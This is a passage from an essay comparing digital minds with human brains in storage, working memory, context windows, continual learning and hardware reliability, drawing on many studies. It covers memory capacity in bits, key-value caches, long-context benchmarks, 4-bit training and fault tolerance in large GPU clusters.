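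Copies can also divide a task among themselves. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search for different pieces of information at the same time. On the company's own research test, this system did 90% better than a single agent. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a related test the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using more computation, with the division into agents as a convenient way to use it.

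Yubin Kim and colleagues controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by comparing single agents with four kinds of team on similar token budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent, because the teams used much of their token budget on communication. Mistakes also spread more when agents worked separately without any check on their work. Adding agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead stayed the same.

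## Storage

A mind needs long-term memory for what it has learned and working memory for what it is currently using. The nearest equivalents in a language model are the parameters and the context window. Machines are far ahead on both in most comparisons, but the figures for brains and machines often measure different things.

### How much people remember

Bostrom's figure of about a billion bits for human long-term memory comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986). According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted, and a comparison group who had never seen the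 material showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer divided the amount retained by the time spent studying and got about 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

A person awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years, and at 2 bits a second would take in 3 billion bits. Landauer also estimated how fast people forget, and his various methods all gave roughly 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The figure is low because recognising something takes very little information. For example, 14 bits are enough to tell 16,000 pictures apart, though each picture contains millions of bits.

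Later estimates are also small. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 5 bits a second, and one who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18. They calculate that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive, according to Scientific American. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that knowing English takes 12.5 million bits, about 1% of Landauer's total. Nearly all of this is for the meanings of 40,000 words, at 300 bits each. Their best guess for grammar is fewer than 1,000 bits.

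These methods mostly capture knowledge that people can report or use deliberately. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure what it takes to learn to ride a bicycle. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar objection to the figure of 10 bits a second, namely that the unconscious control of movement may carry most of a person's information. Zheng and Meister consider unconscious learning and argue that it adds little. Kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes developed a different visual cortex, but what they learned, that lines fall within 40 degrees of the possible 180, is worth only 2 bits. That argument works for a simple regularity in the environment, but a skill as complex as playing the violin could take far more bits.

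### How much the brain could hold

Another approach is to estimate how much one synapse can store and multiply by the number of synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the storage per synapse from electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. They looked for pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same branch of a neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals, so they should have the same strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

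With size as the measure of strength, the paired synapses typically varied by only about 8%. Across the whole sample, the largest synapse was 60 times the size of the smallest. At that precision, this range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, and since 2^4.7 is about 26, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits. The 8% figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same tissue by a different method and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Other synapses hold less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* found only five sizes, or 2 bits, in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals and brain regions.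 With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 2 to 4.7 bits each, a human brain could store between 2 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 bits.

That is at least 200,000 times Landauer's figure. The two estimates don't conflict, because Landauer's is of how much people have retained, not how many settings the hardware has. Hunter (1988) criticised Landauer's work in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, and Landauer made this distinction in the title of the reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

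Several things could explain the gap. The brain can't read a synapse as precisely as a microscope can, because synapses often fail to pass on a signal. Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging out this noise would take seconds to minutes of activity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* therefore distinguishes the number of states a synapse can be in from the amount of information a network can store and reliably retrieve. The brain also probably stores the same information in many places and uses many synapses for seeing and moving. Landauer speculated that the surplus capacity makes human recall flexible and creative.

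### How much a model holds per parameter

Researchers can measure the capacity of a language model more directly, because they control everything it is trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They turned these facts into short biographies and trained models on nothing else. Apart from the name, each person's facts take about 47 bits to record. From how accurately a model reproduced the facts, the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

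Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, and could both recite the facts and use them to answer questions. Reaching this capacity required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models trained with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as much as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

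*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation with random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string predicts its tokens well, so a compression program can use those predictions to store the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised.

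As the researchers added strings, each model memorised more, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,000 strings. Storing each parameter at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision did not increase memorisation.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the example system's trillion parameters could hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, about 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the random-string experiment had 20 million parameters. The example model also stores its parameters at 8 bits and divides them among experts, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that 8-bit storage did not reduce capacity and that using 32 experts reduced it by a factor of only 1.3. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the model would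 hold a thousand times Landauer's figure.

| | What the figure counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English | What an adult speaker has learned about the language | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Landauer's estimate | Everything an adult remembers | 10^9 |
| Example model, usable | The most it could memorise, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| Example model, physical | A trillion parameters at 8 bits | 8 × 10^12 |
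| Brain, physical | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 2 to 4.7 bits | 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 |

The brain has 25 to 600 times the physical capacity of the model, but the model can retain more information than a person. Comparing a model's parameters with Landauer's figure, or a brain's synapses with the random-string result, would confuse physical capacity with retained information.

Nobody knows how much storage all worthwhile knowledge would take. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall, cites a calculation that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. The two collections are different, but the estimates differ by a factor of more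 than 100, which suggests that the storage needed depends heavily on what counts as a fact and how often each fact appears in training.

Limited capacity also affects how a model learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full. They began to do better on text they had never seen only when the training text exceeded what they could hold. This supports the earlier suggestion that limited memory pushes a machine to abstract. The example model's training text far exceeds its capacity. By the loss formula in the previous section, the model would still be unable to predict about 2.7 bits of each token, which is 5.4 × 10^13 bits over 20 trillion tokens, or 15 times its capacity.

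### Working memory and the context window

Bostrom estimates that people can hold four or five chunks in working memory. A chunk is anything familiar enough to treat as a single item. The letters F, B and I are three chunks to a young child but one to most American adults. Chess masters who look at a position from a real game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back from memory. When the pieces are placed at random, masters do little better than weaker players, because they no longer recognise familiar groups.

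Converting chunks to bits doesn't give a fixed capacity either. *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post, points out that seven random digits contain 23 bits and seven random letters contain 33. Someone who can remember seven of either is using the same memory for both. People use codes that suit ordinary life, in which a digit takes up about as much room as a letter.

Several leading models of 2026 accept about a million tokens of context, or around 750,000 words, which would take a person over 50 hours to read. The context window is more like a stack of open books on a desk than like the few things a reader has in mind, so a model's working memory is not 200,000 times as large as ours. A model can copy out any sentence in its context, which no person could do after one reading, but this doesn't show how many of those sentences it can relate to one another in a single step.

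A few researchers have given models the working memory tests that psychologists use on people. In an n-back test, the subject sees a series of letters and has to say whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's performance fell steeply as *n* rose, much as a person's does, even though every letter was still in its context. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis later showed that weaker models did poorly partly because they misunderstood the instructions. Such tests therefore don't reliably measure how many chunks a model can hold.

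### The size of the key-value cache

A context window takes up far more memory than the text in it. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, and then mixes their values in proportion. The keys work like labels on folders, and the values are the contents. The model does this several times in parallel in each layer, in units that engineers call heads. The key-value cache stores all these lists:

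bytes per token = layers × 2 × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. The formula gives 126 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about half a megabyte, per token. The cache for the model's full window of 131,072 tokens takes 68 GB, over 100,000 times as much as the text, which is about half a megabyte. A cache for a million tokens would fill 516 GB of the 536 GB free on the example system.

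Designers have found several ways to shrink the cache. Llama 3.1 already uses one, in which its 128 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would be 16 times as large, and a full context window would take more than a terabyte.

DeepSeek's V3 model compresses each token's keys and values in each layer into 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs from them. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, or about 9 GB for 131,072 tokens. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers look back only 1,024 tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing at that length. In Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from the company behind Kimi K3, three of every four layers update a fixed-size summary instead of caching individual tokens, which reduces the cache by up to 75%.

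A fixed-size summary must lose information as the text gets longer. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) describes the same problem in human memory. Discarded information cannot be recovered, so what to keep has to be chosen before the questions are known. This is probably why designs that use such summaries keep some layers that can still look up every token.

### How well models use long contexts

The first tests of long contexts hid an odd sentence in a long text and required the model to retrieve it. Most models soon scored close to 100%, but they could find the sentence by matching its words to those in the question. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this clue in a 2025 test, NoLiMa. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model can answer only by using the fact that the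 opera house is in Dresden.

| Tokens of text | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short (baseline) | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 75% | 96% |
| 8,000 | 60% | 89% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 82% |
| 32,000 | 38% | 70% |

Both models have windows of about 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B had lost more than half of its accuracy by the time its window was a quarter full.

Newer models do much better, though their accuracy still declines at greater lengths. In a test that OpenAI devised, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 97% with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 86% with 64,000 to 128,000, 58% with 256,000 to 512,000, and 37% above that, up to a million. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% at 256,000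 tokens and 76% at a million, compared with 18.5% at a million for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months earlier. Both companies tested their own models, but a fourfold improvement in four months suggests that the weakness comes largely from training and can be fixed.

Answering questions that depend on the whole text is harder than finding one passage. Amanda Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built a test, Oolong, in which a model must judge many entries and then count or compare them, for example to identify which kind became more common after a certain date. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on texts of 128,000 tokens.

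Irrelevant text can also make a model's answers worse. In 2025, Kelly Hong and colleagues at Chroma, a database company, asked models questions about past conversations. The models answered better when they got only the few hundred relevant tokens than when they got the full record of about 113,000. *Graceful forgetting* gives three arguments against a memory that keeps everything: storage is limited, most of what happens will never matter, and searching takes effort. The Chroma results suggest that the argument about searching applies to machines too.

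### From on-chip memory to the web

A digital mind doesn't need to keep everything in its context. Computers combine a small amount of fast memory with a large amount of slow memory, because fast memory takes up scarce space near the arithmetic units. The table gives typical figures for one accelerator in a current server and the time it would take to read Llama 3.1's 68 GB cache from each level of memory.

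| Level | Capacity | Delay | Data per second | Time to read 68 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chip | about 0.1 GB | well under 1 microsecond | tens of TB | too small to hold it |
| The accelerator's own memory | 192 GB | under 1 microsecond | 8 TB | 9 milliseconds |
| The server's main memory | a few TB | a few microseconds | about 64 GB | 1 second |
| Solid-state drive | up to tens of TB | about 100 microseconds | about 10 GB | 7 seconds |
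| Hard disk | about 30 TB | about 10 milliseconds | about 0.25 GB | 4.5 minutes |
| Database or web search | practically unlimited | 0.05 seconds to several seconds | varies | does not apply |

The memory on the chip could hold the cache for only about 200 tokens. Moving the cache to a hard disk makes it about 30,000 times slower to read. An intermediate level, such as a solid-state drive, can still be worth using. If a user returns to a long conversation after an hour, the system can read the old cache from the drive in 7 seconds. Processing the text again would take at least 13 seconds, even if all eight accelerators in the example system ran continuously at 10^15 operations a second.

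External databases and search engines store text rather than caches. The model, or a program working for it, sends a query and copies the best matches into the context. This takes about a second, which is short for a model that writes for minutes, and people take far longer to look something up. A more serious limitation is that the search only returns matches for what the model queries. If two documents are interesting only in combination, and neither suggests the other, a search for one won't bring up both. A mind that kept both in working memory might notice the connection without looking for it.

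### Would a larger working memory bring new kinds of thought?

Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory could simply see complex relationships. This assumes that working memory limits what people can grasp, and there is some evidence that it does. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people who were used to reading graphs to interpret charts in which the effect of one variable depended on others. For example, whether people prefer fresh cake to frozen might depend on its flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on whether the cake has icing. Accuracy fell when the number of variables went from three to four, and people did no better than chance with five variables. A mind that could hold ten variables at once might immediately understand relationships that people need statistics to work out.

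People with larger working memories also tend to be better at reasoning. Michael Kane and colleagues (2005) reanalyzed many studies and estimated the correlation at about 0.7. But Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) concluded from a large review that practice on memory tasks makes people better at those tasks without making them noticeably more intelligent. Memory and reasoning may both depend on something else, such as control of attention, in which case more storage alone would not improve reasoning.

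Experiments on models partly support Bostrom. Mikita Balesni and colleagues (2024) taught models invented facts that had to be combined, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. Models that had learned the two facts from separate documents could not answer a question that needed both unless they wrote out the intermediate step. When both facts were in the context, which acts as working memory, the models could often answer without writing out that step.

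A model with room for all the relevant facts may still fail to use them. Alex Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a set of entries that fitted easily into its context window and asked for every pair that met a certain condition. It scored less than 0.1%. When they stored the entries outside the window and let the model write programs to examine them and pass pieces to other copies of itself, the score rose to 58%. The improvement came from the kind of laborious calculation that Bostrom hoped a larger memory would make unnecessary.

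In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and some example sentences. The model learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested parts of the book separately, with various models, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the translated examples rather than the explanations of the grammar. The models had apparently matched patterns in the examples instead of working out the language from its rules.

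Bostrom's suggestion remains plausible but unproven. Existing models don't test it well, because a context window is mainly a place to look things up. How many things a model can combine in one step depends on its layers and training, which stay the same when the window is lengthened.

### Learning after deployment

A large memory is of limited use if a mind can't add to it. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters when they release it, and anything the model learns in a conversation is lost when the context is cleared. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that this limitation is the main reason models can't yet replace most office workers. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt, with the teacher writing notes for the next student after every mistake. He argued that nobody could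 learn to play from such notes, however good they were.

Models also learn slowly when their parameters do change. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, a model needed hundreds of exposures to store a fact well. By contrast, people who see 2,500 pictures once, for three seconds each, can later pick out about nine in ten of them from similar ones. Further training can also damage what a model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

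The simplest remedy is to let the model keep notes. Many AI products now save text files about earlier work, which the model reads when it needs them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that combining such a memory with automatic removal of old material from the context raised performance on an internal test of long search tasks by 39%. Removing old material alone raised it by 29%. Notes can record facts and instructions but, as Patel argues, they convey skills poorly.

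Other researchers are trying to change the parameters themselves. Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite new passages as material for its own further training. After training on that material, it answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Its accuracy on earlier passages still tended to fall as it was trained on new ones.

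Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to reduce this forgetting. Their model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any token. To teach it a new fact, they updated only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts. The model had only about a billion parameters and learned isolated facts, so the method has not yet been shown to let a model build up experience in a job over months, as an employee does.

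## Reliability

Measurements show that transistors make far fewer errors than neurons, which Bostrom counts as an advantage of digital minds. It is harder to say how much a machine gains from this, because the reliability of a mind's parts does not determine how well the mind works.

### Noisy neurons and dependable transistors

According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, a typical synapse releases no transmitter about half the time a spike reaches it, so the signal goes no further. *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* estimates that the chance of release is only about 20% at some neurons in the hippocampus. Two neurons often share several synapses, so the connection as a whole is more reliable. *Adenosine A1 receptor activation mediates the developmental shift* reports that, for neurons in one layer of the cortex, immature connections failed 7% of the time and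 mature ones 24%.

Neurons also respond differently to the same stimulus each time. Researchers measure this variability with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. It is 0 for a perfectly regular neuron and 1 for one that fires at random around a fixed average rate. The Fano factor averaged 1.42 in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, according to *Variability of Prefrontal Neuronal Discharges before and after Training*. At that value, a neuron that fires 10 times on average will typically fire between 6 and 14 times.

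Some of the trial-to-trial variation in neurons' responses may be information about something other than the stimulus, rather than error. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* notes that the cells that send input to the visual cortex respond much more consistently than cells in the cortex itself, and that other studies link the extra variation to changes in the overall state of the cortex.

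Synapses could also be more reliable than they are. In the experiment on cortical connections, blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical the brain itself produces, cut the failure rate of mature connections from 24% to 5%. (Caffeine blocks the same receptors.) The brain may hold transmission down to save energy. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* argues that a synapse uses less energy when it doesn't release transmitter for every spike.

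Chips are more reliable than synapses by more than twenty orders of magnitude. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a monitoring system that found 18 cases of otherwise undetected wrong results in 35 million GPU-hours of training. If each GPU performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, there was one incident for every 3 × 10^24 operations. The true error rate could be higher, because a single incident can involve many wrong results and the monitor may have missed some, but no plausible correction would bring it near that of a synapse.

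### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable components. His starting point was majority voting. Three units do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each unit fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail together is

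3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The error rate falls by a factor of more than 30, at three times the cost. Five units would bring it down to 0.001%.

But the voter can fail too, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, the whole arrangement is no better than one unit. Von Neumann therefore replaced every wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal, and read the bundle as "yes" if nearly all of its wires were on and "no" if nearly all were off. After each operation, another layer of components compares small groups of wires drawn at random from the bundle, which pushes a bundle that is 90% on back towards 100%. No single component can then spoil the result. In the version he analysed most fully, the components still had to fail less than about 1% of the time, because worse ones add errors faster than the comparisons remove them.

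The method also required a very large amount of hardware. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each making an error once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours without an error, the computer would have needed about 14,000 wires in every bundle.

A brain can get a steady result from unreliable synapses by adding up the effects of many of them. If 100 synapses each pass on a spike half the time, about 50 will do so, give or take 5, which is an error of 10%. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10,000 synapses, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of their number. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom infers that a digital mind could do without such redundancy, though he claims only "some efficiency gains" from removing it.

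### How coarse can the arithmetic be?

Bostrom expects these gains from elements that are both reliable and precise. Neural networks need much less precision than most scientific computing. Designers have moved from 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 values, to 8-bit numbers, which can take 256, and now to 4-bit numbers, which can take 16, because chips do less precise arithmetic faster.

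Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that stretches these values to fit. A result of 2.4 must be rounded to 2 or 3. Always rounding to the nearest value could push thousands of small updates in the same direction, and the errors would build up over a training run. Engineers can avoid this by rounding at random, with a 40% chance that 2.4 becomes 3 and a 60% chance that it becomes 2, so that the average is correct. They add this noise on purpose and rely on the network to average it out, much as a brain may do with its synapses.

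In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that on most tests the model performed about as well as the same model trained with 8-bit numbers, but it was slightly worse on coding. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit methods with 16-bit training on a trillion tokens. The best method's final loss was higher than that of 16-bit training by about 0.8% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 1.2% for one with 8 billion.

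By the loss formula given earlier for language models, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 40% more computing to make up the 0.8% difference. The speedup from 4-bit arithmetic can outweigh this extra computing. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from other models and other text.

These results depend on keeping part of the model at higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues left the last 15% of the layers in 16-bit form. When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Short experiments would have missed this, and could also have favored the wrong method, because methods that turned out worse often looked better for the first 150 billion tokens.

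Parameters can be even less precise if the rest of the calculation stays more precise. In 2025 Shuming Ma and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all of which could only be −1, 0 or 1, and used 8-bit numbers for the signals passing between layers. It did about as well as other open models of its size. Each of these three-valued parameters can hold at most 1.6 bits, less than half of the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found models could memorise, so such a model probably needs more parameters to store the same number of facts.

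Hardware errors are rarer than rounding errors but can be much larger. In the 16-bit format most common in training, eight of the bits set the number's size on an exponential scale. According to a formula in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping one of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by between 2 and about 10^38. A network that tolerates millions of slightly wrong numbers may still fail if one is 10^38 times too large. Bostrom was therefore right about reliability, though mostly wrong about precision. Four-bit arithmetic needs little hardware because one small circuit does each multiplication, with no duplicates to correct its errors. This works only if the circuit almost never gets a bit wrong.

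### Why large clusters keep failing

A machine made of very reliable parts will still fail often if it has enough parts and needs all of them to work. Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78% of these interruptions to hardware, with GPUs responsible for 30% of the total and their memory for 17%.

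At that rate, each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment would run for almost six years between interruptions. If failures are independent, a cluster of *n* GPUs fails *n* times as often as one, so a cluster of a million would fail every three minutes. Network links have the same problem. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if every link lasted five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour.

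One failed chip usually stops the whole training run, because all the others need its results to continue. The machine lacks the redundancy that lets a brain keep working when a neuron dies. Operators limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and training state. After a failure, they replace the faulty server with a spare, load the last checkpoint on every machine and repeat the work done since.

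Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work repeated after a failure. In 1974, John Young calculated that the best interval between checkpoints is about √(2*sM*), where *s* is the time each save stalls the run and *M* is the average time between failures. With a stall of 30 seconds and a failure every three hours, the operator should save about every 13 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 7% of the time. With a failure every 18 minutes, the interval falls to about 4 minutes and the loss rises to about 24%, not counting the time to restart. Storing and moving the data faster reduces these losses. For its first Gemini models, Google kept duplicate copies of the model's state in the memory of running machines and recovered from those, according to *Gemini* (2023).

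*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 40% fewer interruptions per GPU than in the earlier Llama 3 run. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Meta's figure for a cluster of that size is every 18 minutes, so failures grew faster than the number of GPUs.

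| Training system | Chips | Time between interruptions | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 GPUs | 3 hours | over 90% |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 GPUs | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restart after each failure | about 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restart of one group only | about 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 80% |

The 44% follows from a restart time of ten minutes, which leaves eight minutes of training between failures. Salpekar and colleagues improved on this by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group catches up by copying the current parameters from neighbouring groups. Each failure then stalls training for about three minutes instead of ten.

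Hardware failures interrupted Google's training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour, but the system dropped the affected chips and continued at about 97% of full speed until they were working again. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, and the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Many failures don't require new hardware. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU system, both cited in *Leto* (2026). Newer chips are not always more reliable. In another study cited in *Leto*, H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, perhaps because they had more than twice as much memory.

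Large machines need redundancy, but much less than in von Neumann's scheme. Triplicating every part would reduce the hardware's useful output by two-thirds, while spares, checkpoints and restarts reduce it by 5 to 20% in the better systems. Less redundancy is enough because most failures are obvious. The system only has to detect that a chip has stopped, and doesn't need to vote constantly on whether each answer is right.

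### Silent data corruption

Chips sometimes return a wrong result without signaling an error, a failure called silent data corruption. Storage usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the system detect and repair a flipped bit, but many arithmetic circuits have no such protection. High temperatures can trigger these errors, and a chip that first worked correctly can start producing them as it ages, according to *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*.

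Operators find these errors at fairly similar rates. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours come to one per 1.9 million. In Meta's later job, corruption or other numerical faults caused 37 of 678 interruptions, or about one per 1.5 million GPU-hours. At these rates, operators of a 100,000-GPU cluster would detect an incident every 15 to 35 hours. The true rate must be higher, because these counts exclude undetected errors.

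A few faulty machines cause most of the problems. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven servers, and finding some of them took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tests.

Operators usually check for corruption by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. Repeating everything would double the computation, so they repeat only what looks suspicious. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's system immediately replayed any training step with odd statistics and compared short summaries of each chip's results, called checksums, to find the one that differed. It replayed 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays confirmed a hardware error, which is about one error per 6,700 training steps. Finding a faulty chip took minutes,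 whereas in earlier runs it could take many hours.

Meta also uses voting. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a system for its AMD chips that first uses a replay to confirm that something is wrong. The system then compares the results of the GPUs in a server and removes the server if one GPU's result differs from all the rest. This is close to von Neumann's majority vote, but it runs only when there is reason to suspect an error. Such checks can add little overhead, since the monitoring system that found the 18 incidents slowed training by 0.86%.

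Watching for sudden jumps in the training loss may miss the most harmful hardware errors. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted numbers while training two small models. Errors in most parts of a layer made the loss jump visibly, but later training corrected this. Errors in the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. The models had fewer than 150 million parameters and the errors were far more frequent than in real clusters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large training runs.

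### Wear, fatigue and backup

Chips usually wear out within years, while a neuron in the cortex can last a lifetime, so Bostrom overstates the reliability of microprocessors when he contrasts them with brains that tire and decay. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

Brains lose performance with age, and noise may be part of the reason. Zang, Khanal and colleagues recorded 18,755 neurons in 149 mice aged 3 to 20 months, roughly equivalent to people aged 23 to 70 (*Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*, 2026). After a stimulus, neural activity varied more from trial to trial in older mice. They were no slower on average, but their response times were less consistent and they made slightly more mistakes. The study can't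 establish that the noise caused the mistakes, since many other things change with age.

A digital mind's main advantage is that it can outlive its hardware. When a machine fails, an operator can load the mind's files onto a new one, which no one can yet do with a brain.

Stored files can also become corrupted. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that when CERN, the European physics laboratory, checked about 97 petabytes of data in 2007, roughly 1.2 bytes in every billion had been permanently corrupted. At that rate, a copy of the example system's trillion parameters would contain about 1,200 bad bytes. Checksums reveal the damage, which can then be repaired from a second copy. If each of three copies had a 5% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 8,000. But the losses may not be independent,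 because a software bug, a cyberattack or a decision to delete the files could destroy every copy at once.

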